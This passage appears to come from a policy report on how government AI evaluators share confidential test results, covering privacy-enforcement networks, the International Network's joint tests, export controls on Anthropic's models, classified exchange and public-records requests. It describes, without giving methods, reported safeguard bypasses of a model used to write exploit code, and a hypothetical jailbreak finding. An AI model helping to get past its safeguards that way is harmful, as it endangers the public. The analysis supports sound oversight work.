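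A separate system, GPEN Alert, lets participating authorities see which others are investigating the same company or practice. The FTC and agencies from seven other countries launched it in October 2015, using technology based on the FTC's database of consumer complaints. To use GPEN Alert, an authority must sign a memorandum of understanding, and its staff need security credentials.

Wired-Gov's 2015 announcement, *Alert to help cross border privacy enforcement*, said that participants could not yet share detailed confidential matters or consumer complaints, even through this restricted system. The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide association of privacy regulators, now lists the system as a platform for confidential information about investigations. Both descriptions can be right, because the existence of an investigation is often confidential. Once two authorities know they are investigating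 the same company, they can arrange a fuller exchange between themselves.

In 2014 the Assembly decided to create its own Global Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation Arrangement, which is not legally binding. Participants agree to keep requests and shared information confidential, use the information only for the purpose for which they received it, and get the sender's written consent before passing it on. They can also choose not to share personal data at all.

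The Global Privacy Assembly encourages every enforcement authority among its members to join the Enforcement Cooperation Arrangement (Global Privacy Assembly's *Become a participant in Enforcement Cooperation Arrangement*). It has more than 130 accredited members (Global Privacy Assembly's *Participation in the Assembly*) but lists only 19 participants in the Arrangement. The FTC and the French, Italian and Japanese regulators are not among them.

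The newest scheme is the Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement (Global CAPE). It belongs to the Global CBPR Forum, a group of governments that certifies companies transferring personal data. *ICO joins global data protection and privacy programme* (Say, 2024) reports that the British regulator joined Global CAPE in 2024, which let it cooperate with the other members without a separate memorandum for each country.

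The text, Global CBPR Forum's *Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement* (2023), creates no binding obligations. A participant can decline a request for almost any reason, including a lack of staff. Several of its terms would suit AI evaluators:

- An authority that asks for information states what it will use it for and who will see it.
- An authority that wants confidential information also sends an up-to-date account of any laws that could force it to disclose what it receives.
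- A recipient that has to disclose the information tries to give the sender ten days' notice.
- An authority that leaves the scheme must continue to protect what it has received.

The members did not agree on a common limit on use. The two authorities in each exchange must therefore set one themselves, although a network should save them that part of the negotiation.

Global CAPE's membership is also narrower than the number of agencies suggests. The Global CBPR Forum's *Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement* lists 29 agencies from 14 jurisdictions, none of them in the EU, and 16 of the agencies are from Taiwan, which takes part as Chinese Taipei. This list and the Assembly's both include Mexico's former privacy institute, which Mexico abolished in March 2025, so an authority that relied on either list could address a file to a defunct body.

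| Network | Members | Participants in the part meant for confidential material |
|---|---|---|
| European Competition Network | 28 authorities | All 28 |
| GPEN | 59 authorities in 2016 | 8 at the launch of GPEN Alert in 2015 |
| Global Privacy Assembly | More than 130 authorities | 19 |
| Global CAPE | 29 agencies in 14 jurisdictions | All 29, but each pair agrees on permitted uses |

In both GPEN and the Assembly, about one in seven members joined the restricted part. The GPEN figures are ten years old, and participation in its alert system may have grown since. There appears to be no public count of confidential exchanges under any of the voluntary schemes, so a long list of participants does not show that they use the scheme.

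Evidence is better for what the authorities do together without exchanging secrets. The Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025) describes closed sessions in which regulators discuss current problems. Earlier sessions covered TikTok and ChatGPT. One session led to a joint statement on data scraping, the automated copying of personal information from websites, which 12 authorities signed in August 2023. They then discussed it with social media companies, and 16 authorities signed a concluding statement in October 2024. The sessions are for sharing expertise and non-confidential information, so a regulator with strict secrecy laws can easily attend.

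### The International Network and its joint tests

The International Network grew out of a statement that governments signed in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, pointed out that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms. The statement said only that cooperation "may include" activities such as sharing information and developing tests together.

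The members first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. In 2025 they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the name and concentrated on the science of measurement. Britain is coordinating the Network's work in 2026. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government's CAISI takes part to promote innovation, American values and opposition to "authoritarian influence".

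The Network has published three joint testing exercises:

- **November 2024.** The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its abilities in several languages, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.
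- **February 2025.** Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a study of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, which Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) summarises.
- **July 2025.** Nine members, without the United States, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking.

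The July exercise required little confidential information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the purpose was to improve testing methods, not to rate particular products. The fraud and leakage tests used 158 tasks, of which Kenya wrote ten and the rest came from public collections. The report on those tests identifies the models only as A, B, C and D. The exercise was a sensible way for the nine participants to learn to test together, but it provides almost no evidence of how they would handle an unreleased model or a developer's documents.

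The members' roles differed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied the published record of all three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some tests of their own. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, although Kenya designed tasks and both countries analysed results. The published reports may omit some of their work, and either country may have chosen its role.

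The whole Network appears not to have held an exercise since July 2025, but Singapore and South Korea continued as a pair. The third exercise had suggested that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the two institutes investigated this further with 12 routine office and web tasks.

### No public rule for company secrets

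The International Network of AI Safety Institutes does not appear to have published any rule on exchanging confidential company material. In its mission statement, the Network promises to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", but it does not define that phrase. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what evaluators should share among the questions members had not agreed on.

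The guidance that the members completed in 2026 does not answer it either. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside testers on running tests that software can grade, for example by keeping full logs and recording whether a model's safeguards were on. It does not cover how to interpret results or how to test whether safeguards can be broken, the method UK AISI used to find the weakness in the invented case. AISI says the members will work on further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

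Canada's institute has come closest to proposing a rule. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. The public should learn what the test was for, how it worked and how uncertain the results are. Evaluators should keep methods for getting past safeguards out of public reports, but could send them securely to the developer or to "government institutions like the members" of the Network.

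UK AISI could not rely on that suggestion to send part (d) of its report to nine other governments. The post is advice to evaluators in general and does not cover a developer's consent, the recipient's disclosure laws, limits on use or what happens after a leak. The members may have confidential working rules on these points, but those rules could not release UK AISI from its duty to the developer, and a developer that has never seen them cannot judge how well they would protect its documents.

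### Thurnherr's three classes

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) is the most detailed public proposal on what to send the Network. Lara Thurnherr also co-wrote the Oxford brief on cooperation between UK AISI and the EU AI Office. The proposal starts from the fact that the British and American institutes know much more than the other members. Sharing could help the members agree on risks, trust each other and avoid duplicated work, but it could also lead companies to withhold information, and any leaks could help criminals or rival states.

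Her method asks two questions about each piece of information. Could it include a company's proprietary information? Could it help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security if it leaked? If both answers are no, the institute should share it with the whole Network. If either answer is yes, it should not do so for now. Everything else needs a decision case by case. This produces three classes:

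| Class | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Testing standards, definitions of an incident, testing software, lessons on running an institute | Share with the Network |
| "Gray area" | Results shared after a model's release, detailed test methods, risk estimates, early research | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Results shared before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Keep from the Network, but perhaps share with particular allies |

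A test result's classification can therefore change on the day the developer releases the model. Thurnherr reasons that sharing results before release could give competitors valuable information and damage an institute's relationship with the developer. After release, the harm depends more on how much detail the institute shares. She calls the scheme provisional and notes that it would need to change if the institutes gained the power to compel companies to provide information.

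The classes show how risky it is to share something, but not whether sharing it is legal. To share a developer's secrets, even with a trusted ally, a safety body would still need the developer's consent or another legal basis.

### The invented case under her proposal

Before the release, the scheme would keep nearly all of UK AISI's report from the full Network. The scores in part (a) and the redacted logs in part (c) are results from an unreleased model, and the technical documents in part (b) are company secrets. The attack details in part (d) should be in the strictest class because they are a working way to get dangerous instructions, even though they might look like a "detailed test method", which is in the gray area.

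UK AISI could still consider telling CAISI and the EU AI Office, but the scheme does not say how to choose a trusted partner. Both bodies raise concerns, because American policy towards UK AISI changed twice within a month in autumn 2026 and the EU AI Office can fine the developer.

After the release, part (a) moves into the gray area, which fits the earlier conclusion that the developer's claim over a score weakens once others can test the product. The scheme works less well for part (d), because if the developer has not fixed the weakness, the attack details become more dangerous on release day, when anyone with access to the model can use them. UK AISI should protect part (d) until the weakness is fixed, regardless of the release date.

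The two questions also don't cover personal data. A log could contain no company secrets and nothing useful to an attacker, yet still identify the third party in part (c). UK AISI would have to redact the identifying details before applying the scheme.

### Who is left out of a small group

If UK AISI warned only CAISI and the EU AI Office, and the developer then sold the model worldwide without fixing the weakness, the Network's seven other members would have the product in their markets without knowing about the danger. They may also be the least able to discover it themselves. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in tests does not give a country the means to run its own, and that more access on the same terms would not change this.

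Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the July 2025 exercise, the AI systems that graded the agents were least reliable in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu. Safeguards can also work less well in languages that developers test less. The model in the invented case might therefore be more dangerous in Kenya than in Britain, and the small group probably wouldn't check.

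A small group is still the right choice for parts (b) and (d). Kenya does not need the safeguard designs to protect its citizens, and the attack details would help it only if it were checking a repair. Each extra copy of part (d) increases the chance of a disaster everywhere, including in Kenya. The argument for sharing a short warning more widely is much stronger, because it can help a government and gives an attacker little.

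The Network could therefore set different rules for different material:

- **Every member** would receive a short warning on the day of release if a serious weakness remained. It would name the product and the general area of danger, but not the method or the scores.
- **Members that meet published security conditions** could receive scores and redacted logs, where the law allows.
- **Named specialists** could receive attack details if they needed them to check a repair.

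Any member should be able to receive scores if it has secure storage, provides a written account of its disclosure laws, and makes promises about use and onward disclosure. This would keep the inner group from being permanently limited to its founding countries. Experience with the privacy networks suggests that many members would not apply, so all members should receive the warning whether or not they join the inner group.

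UK AISI would still need permission to send the release-day warning. The simplest solution is to include that permission in the testing agreement and name all ten members as recipients. A developer might accept this more readily than an earlier warning because it would no longer reveal an unannounced product, and the developer could avoid the warning altogether by fixing the weakness before release.

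A brief warning has its own drawbacks. If it leaked, attackers would know which model to examine, although not how. A country that cannot run tests might also struggle to act on the warning, but its government could delay using the model, alert banks or hospitals, and ask the developer what it planned to do. Once the model is on sale, a member with enough staff and computing power can test it without special access.

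Even a confidential warning to all ten members of the Network would not reach most of the world. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria are not members, although the July 2025 exercise tested agents in Hindi and Telugu. People who use a model in those countries would depend on a public notice from the developer or an evaluator, which would be safest after the weakness is fixed.

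## Export controls, classified results and government requests to withhold

A developer's consent releases an agency only from the duties it owes to that developer. A government may still restrict the same material because it considers a model, or a finding about one, a security matter. It can require an export licence, classify the tests, or ask the developer not to cooperate with a foreign evaluator, and the United States did all three in 2026.

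### How export controls apply to information

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go abroad. The main American statute for products with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover technology as well as physical goods, so emailing a document can be an export.

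Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a British specialist on loan from UK AISI to CAISI opened a controlled file in an American office, that would count as an export to Britain.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also require a single company to obtain a licence by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

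### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter about two models it had just released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reported that the requirement applied to foreign governments, and it also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it shut down both models for everyone.

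The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said that the US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a method that defeated them broadly.

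The Commerce Department eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted all remaining controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

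Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised to work with the government on standards for releases and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the department set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

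CAISI's role matters to foreign evaluators. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that assesses models, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI also tested the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

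A British warning to CAISI could therefore contribute to an order that cuts off UK AISI's access to the model. The draft waiver for the invented case would not clearly prevent this, because it lets the agencies use shared information to "prevent harm". A developer might ask for a clause that rules out export restrictions, but CAISI could hardly make that promise for the whole Commerce Department.

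### The dispute over the legal basis

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied on two provisions. The first lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which the department used these grounds against all foreign persons worldwide.

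Critics also doubt that using a model over the internet is an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

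According to the Harvard Law Review, a user receives the model's answers but never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. The government's best reply is distillation, in which a foreign company could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreign person the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

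Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the directive went beyond the statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The government withdrew the licence requirement a week later, and no court appears to have decided the question. The critics have the stronger argument about remote access, but that is little help to a company that must comply within 90 minutes or face penalties.

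### When a report is itself controlled

The June letter restricted the models but not reports about them, so UK AISI could still use the results it had already collected. A report needs separate analysis under the definition of "technology", which in the statute means information "necessary" for the development, production or use of another item. The regulations say "required" instead of "necessary". A report is therefore more likely to need a licence if it would help someone build or operate something the government already controls.

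Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between a model's weights, its answers and remote access to it. The weights fit the export rules best because they are the technology itself. Some answers might also qualify, such as information needed for equipment or software used in cyberattacks. The same reasoning suggests the following for an evaluator's files:

| Material | Does it probably need an export licence? |
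|---|---|
| Scores and a judgement of how serious a weakness is | No, because nobody needs them to build or use a controlled item |
| A general description of how safeguards failed | Usually not |
| The developer's safeguard designs | Only if they are necessary for a controlled item, or a letter covers them |
| Test logs | Possibly, if they contain the model's dangerous answers |
| Attack details | Possibly, especially if they include working attack code |

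Evaluation logs may contain export-controlled technology, which is easy to overlook. If a model explains how to produce a toxin on the control list, the request might not be controlled technology, but the answer could be, unless it only repeats published information. UK AISI should remove such answers from a log before sending it, even if it has already removed every name.

Export controls exempt some cybersecurity reports. The United States, Britain and the EU follow an international control list that covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections. Since 2017 this control has exempted vulnerability reports sent to the people responsible for fixing the vulnerability or coordinating the repair. A report to the developer would normally qualify, but a report to a foreign evaluator would be less certain to qualify unless the evaluator was helping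 with the repair.

American controls can also apply to technology after it leaves the United States. If a developer sends controlled safeguard designs to UK AISI and the institute forwards them to Brussels, the second transfer is a "reexport" and may need its own licence. UK AISI should therefore ask the developer whether any of its documents are controlled, and also check British export rules. A score that UK AISI produced itself does not need a reexport licence merely because the model is American.

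### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, archived by AGORA as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

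The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not specify whether those partners can include foreign evaluators. It allows agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but has no similar provision for foreign governments.

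The order is supposed to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property and to limit how officials use and disclose what they see, but it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer that wants legally binding protection would need a contract or would have to rely on a statute such as the Trade Secrets Act. The order also bars the use of its provisions to create a mandatory licence for releasing models.

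The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified. The White House would not publish the framework, although it is unclassified.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages of records but had blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In November the government refused to hand over key documents, The Information reported, and there is still no sign of a published framework. A foreign evaluator cannot tell from public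 sources whether the confidentiality terms would let CAISI share a result with it.

### What CAISI still publishes

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* states that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, the same month as the order. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, responded to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings and asked the White House to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, complained in August that the results were no longer appearing.

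The halt was only partial. NIST lists later assessments of Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3. CAISI's latest draft guidance, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

The public record since June therefore seems to contain CAISI's findings on Chinese models but not comparable reports on the leading American ones. A foreign evaluator can read about a weakness in Kimi K3 on NIST's website but would probably need a confidential channel to learn about a similar weakness in an American model.

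### The request to withhold models from UK AISI

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

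The official reason was to secure American systems first. A senior administration official also told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic appears to have complied. It made Mythos 5.1 available only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the government to add foreign partners.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give models to UK AISI before release. The Straits Times carried the story from Reuters, which had not yet received comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. The 17 days between the two newspaper reports may not be the length of the restriction, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when the first report appeared.

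It is unclear whether American agencies still test new models first, and the Reuters story gives no date for UK AISI's access to Mythos 5.1.

### A request is not a legal order

The September request had no publicly stated legal basis, so OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully have refused it. The June letter, however, claimed authority under export control law, and ignoring it could have led to penalties. A company that receives such a letter can challenge it in court, as one of Anthropic's customers did. A judge would have much less to review in a request like September's, because the company is free to refuse it.

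A refusal may still have consequences. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes an earlier request in June that OpenAI offer its next model only to users the government had approved. OpenAI did so. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The letter to Anthropic gave companies good reason to take that remark seriously.

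The legal effect of a request to withhold also depends on who receives it. If the White House asks OpenAI to withhold a model from UK AISI, OpenAI can decide for itself, but CAISI's officials will normally have to follow the same instruction because they work for the executive branch. Neither instruction binds UK AISI, which could still send the EU AI Office a report on a model it had already tested, subject to its duties to the developer. Washington might respond by restricting UK AISI's access to the next model.

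A testing agreement could reduce the uncertainty by requiring the developer, where the law allows, to tell UK AISI when a government has asked it to withhold a model. UK AISI would then know that a delay had a political cause and not mistake it for a technical problem or a loss of trust.

### How classified exchange works

Governments can share a dangerous finding through the system they built for military and intelligence secrets. An official classifies the document according to the damage its disclosure could cause. Readers must need the information for their work and hold a suitable security clearance, which a government grants after checking their background. The document stays on approved computer systems or in approved rooms.

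A security-of-information agreement extends this protection to another government. Britain and the United States have had a General Security Agreement since 1961. The EU signed one with the United States in 2007 and one with Britain in December 2020. Both EU agreements cover the European Commission, and therefore the EU AI Office.

These agreements match each side's classification levels, so that the recipient knows how to protect a foreign document:

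| EU marking | British equivalent | American equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| EU TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET |
| EU SECRET | SECRET | SECRET |
| EU CONFIDENTIAL | None; Britain protects it as SECRET | CONFIDENTIAL |
| EU RESTRICTED | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | None |

The gaps in the table can cause practical problems. The United States has no classification that matches the UK's OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, so if UK AISI gives a report that marking, the two governments must agree on how to handle it. The SECRET marking has a clear equivalent everywhere, but fewer people can read a report that carries it.

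Recipients must also respect originator control, which bars them from passing on or declassifying material without the consent of the body that supplied it. If UK AISI sent CAISI a classified report, CAISI could not forward it to a White House office or another country without British permission. The EU agreements also allow recipients to use the information only for the purpose for which the other side supplied it.

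Originator control is a strong rule, but an English court has overridden it. Binyam Mohamed, a British resident held by the United States, sought evidence that he had been tortured. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about his treatment, despite the foreign secretary's objection that this would damage intelligence sharing. An American court had already made findings about the same treatment, which weakened the case for secrecy. In the Justice and Security Act 2013, Parliament stopped courts from ordering disclosure of intelligence material in this type of lawsuit.

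An agency that shares a company's secrets under a security agreement still needs consent, a statutory gateway or a defence. Marking the developer's safeguard designs SECRET does not release UK AISI from its duty of confidence or make it a "regulatory authority" under Article 78 of the AI Act. The benefit of the classified route is that the recipient has tested procedures and a legal duty to protect the material.

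### The price of secrecy

Classification offers the most settled protection for material that could help an attacker. Officials in all three governments already work under detailed instructions, so evaluators do not have to write their own storage rules or debate what "confidential" means. UK AISI and CAISI would find sharing classified results easier than most evaluators would, because their governments have exchanged secrets for decades and some of CAISI's agreements with developers already allow testing in classified environments.

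The main drawback of classifying a result is that few people can then read it. An engineer who could quickly repair the safeguard may have no clearance. American clearances are normally open only to citizens, and AI companies employ many foreigners. A specialist at the EU AI Office might have to wait months for a background check. There appears to be no public figure for how many of the Office's technical staff have clearances.

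Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, it did not detail the security concern in its letter. Anthropic and outside experts could dispute the danger only because they learned which technique had prompted the concern. Anthropic then found that weaker models could do the same things, and over 80 security executives argued publicly that the government had exaggerated the danger, according to Spencer Fane. If the finding had remained classified, few of them could have checked it.

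A classified finding is also hard to act on publicly. The EU AI Office could not easily use one to justify a fine, because a company accused of breaking EU law normally has the right to see the evidence against it. A health ministry could not quote one when warning hospitals about a product. The recipient would have to find the weakness in its own tests or ask the sender to declassify part of the report.

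### Part (d) of the invented report

Part (d) is the only part clearly suited to the classified route, because it contains the details an attacker would need to exploit the weakness. Britain classifies information as SECRET if its disclosure could threaten lives or seriously damage national security, among other harms. If the dangerous instructions would help someone make a biological weapon, the full method could well meet that standard. If they would only help someone commit minor fraud, the method would not meet it, and classifying the method would keep it from people who could fix the weakness.

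UK AISI should put part (d) in a separate annex and leave the rest of the report unclassified where possible. Intelligence agencies often do something similar with a "tear line", putting a version of the report that more people may read below the line. The unclassified report could state that the model's safeguards have a serious weakness and name the general area of danger. CAISI's staff could then start their own tests without waiting for a cleared colleague to open the annex.

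The developer should receive the attack details through a secure channel before UK AISI classifies its annex, because the developer's engineers have to make the repair. UK AISI could ask the developer to limit how many people read the details, as companies often do with unpatched software flaws. Sharing the details this way would be faster than finding cleared engineers in the three weeks before release.

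CAISI could receive the annex if it needed to check the repair. UK AISI would send it to named, cleared specialists under the 1961 agreement, and originator control would bar them from passing it to other agencies. That restriction is especially useful at CAISI because evaluators from across the government may join a test there. UK AISI would still need the developer's consent to share any part of the annex that revealed the safeguard designs. Without that consent, it would have to rely on the public-interest defence.

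Once UK AISI can name the model without disclosing the developer's plans, it should at first give the EU AI Office only a general warning. If the weakness remained after release, a security-cleared specialist at the Office might need the full method to test European versions of the product. The 2020 agreement would protect the annex, but before sharing it, UK AISI would have to check that it contained no controlled American technology.

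The classification should also have an early review date. UK AISI could reconsider it 30 days after the developer confirms a repair, after testing whether the method works on other companies' models. If it works on them, the method should stay secret for longer. Otherwise UK AISI could publish a summary of the weakness, so that independent researchers can check its judgement and other developers can look for the same mistake.

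## What can happen after the information is sent

A lawful transfer can still harm the developer or the sender later. A regulator may use a safety finding to punish the developer, a journalist may obtain it through a public-records request, or a litigant may demand it in court. Officials may also leak it, and hackers may steal it. Promises between agencies can reduce some of these risks, but they do not bind courts or prevent theft.

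### When a safety result becomes evidence

Secrecy rules do not prevent the recipient from using the information for other purposes. The EU AI Office could keep UK AISI's report entirely confidential and still rely on it when fining the developer, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Office to protect information but does not generally ban using it for enforcement.

EU antitrust law is stricter. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may use what it finds in an inspection only for the purpose it gave for that inspection, but may open a new investigation to check something it came across by chance. A report from a foreign evaluator doesn't automatically come with such a purpose, so UK AISI should state one in writing before sending the report.

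Officials can't forget what they have read, even if a rule limits how they may use it. In the early 1990s, the European Commission demanded a copy of the contract between SEP, a Dutch electricity company, and Statoil, a Norwegian gas supplier. SEP objected because the Commission would normally send a copy to the Dutch government, which part-owned Statoil's competitor Gasunie. The Court of Justice agreed that secrecy rules gave SEP too little protection, since officials who had seen the contract could hardly ignore it when setting policy for Gasunie. SEP still had to give the Commission the contract, but it could challenge a decision to pass it on, according to the 1994 judgment in the legal database Lexploria.

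Reusing the information can also ruin the recipient's own case. Britain's financial regulator compelled two former Rabobank traders, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to answer questions about the rigging of an interest rate. It then showed their answers to one of their colleagues, who later became a witness for American prosecutors. A jury convicted both men, but a US appeals court threw out the convictions in 2017. The US Constitution bars prosecutors from using compelled testimony, even if a foreign government compelled it, and the prosecutors could not show that the witness's evidence was unaffected by the traders' answers. This right protects individuals, including a developer's engineers, but not American companies.

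Sending more than an investigation needs can be unlawful too. In a 1988 judgment, available on BAILII, the EU's court ordered an institution to pay compensation after it gave investigators information about one of its officials. Some of that information was irrelevant to the investigation and helped bring about the official's arrest.

The draft waiver for the hypothetical case would let the EU AI Office act on UK AISI's warning but bar it from using the shared material as evidence for a fine. To comply, the Office would have to show where its own evidence came from. It could restrict the report to a small team, record who read it and have officials outside that team write the formal requests to the developer. Asking several developers the same broad question about unusual wording would be easier to defend than asking one developer about the exact weakness in the report.

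This separation would strain an understaffed office, and if the Office cannot reproduce the result, the developer may avoid a fine for a danger that officials know is real. The separation is still worthwhile, because without it developers would stop giving UK AISI access. The limit should not protect outsiders, though. If the logs show that somebody is planning an attack, the police should be able to use them.

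### Public-records requests

Evaluators are government bodies, so the public can request their records. These requests sometimes reveal dealings with companies. IAPP's *Irish DPC submits draft decision inquiry into Instagram* cites a Politico report that the campaign group noyb used freedom-of-information law to obtain documents about the Irish privacy regulator's meetings with Facebook in 2017 and 2018.

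In the United States, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information the government obtained from a "person". The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money each shop received through the food stamp programme, and lower courts ordered the release because it would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is essential, so a careful developer will get one.

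Material that CAISI receives from UK AISI can qualify for the exemption, because a federal appeals court held in 1977 that a foreign state bank was a "person" under it. But the information must also be commercial. A British official's opinion of a model might not be, and the exemption for internal government discussions generally covers only American agencies. Congress has let the Defense and Energy Departments withhold sensitive information received from foreign governments, but it has not given the Commerce Department the same power. Unless someone classifies UK AISI's opinion, that opinion may therefore have less protection under American law than the developer's documents.

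Britain's Freedom of Information Act has three relevant exemptions:

- **Confidences (section 41).** This covers information that an authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which somebody could sue.
- **Commercial interests (section 43).** This covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm a business.
- **International relations (section 27).** This covers confidential information from another state or an international organisation, and releases that would harm Britain's foreign relations.

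Authorities must weigh the public interest before using section 43 or 27 to withhold information. Section 41 has no separate balancing test, although the public-interest defence to a claim for breach of confidence still matters. Section 41 also does not cover information an authority produced itself, so UK AISI would probably need section 43 to withhold its own scores.

The EU AI Office follows Regulation 1049/2001, which covers documents held by the Commission, whoever wrote them. The Commission must refuse a request if release would harm international relations. It must also refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an "overriding public interest" requires disclosure.

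EU courts let the Commission presume that antitrust and merger files are confidential as a whole, but they have given drug companies less protection. In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), the Court of Justice upheld a decision by the European Medicines Agency to release a clinical study report with some passages removed, because the company had not shown specifically how releasing the remaining passages would harm it. No court appears to have decided which approach applies to documents about AI models. Article 78 supports a presumption of secrecy, but a developer should be ready to justify withholding each passage.

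Suppose all three evaluators hold the developer's technical documents, which are part (b) of the invented report. The model has been on sale for a year, someone has used it to help commit a serious attack, and a journalist asks each evaluator for the documents.

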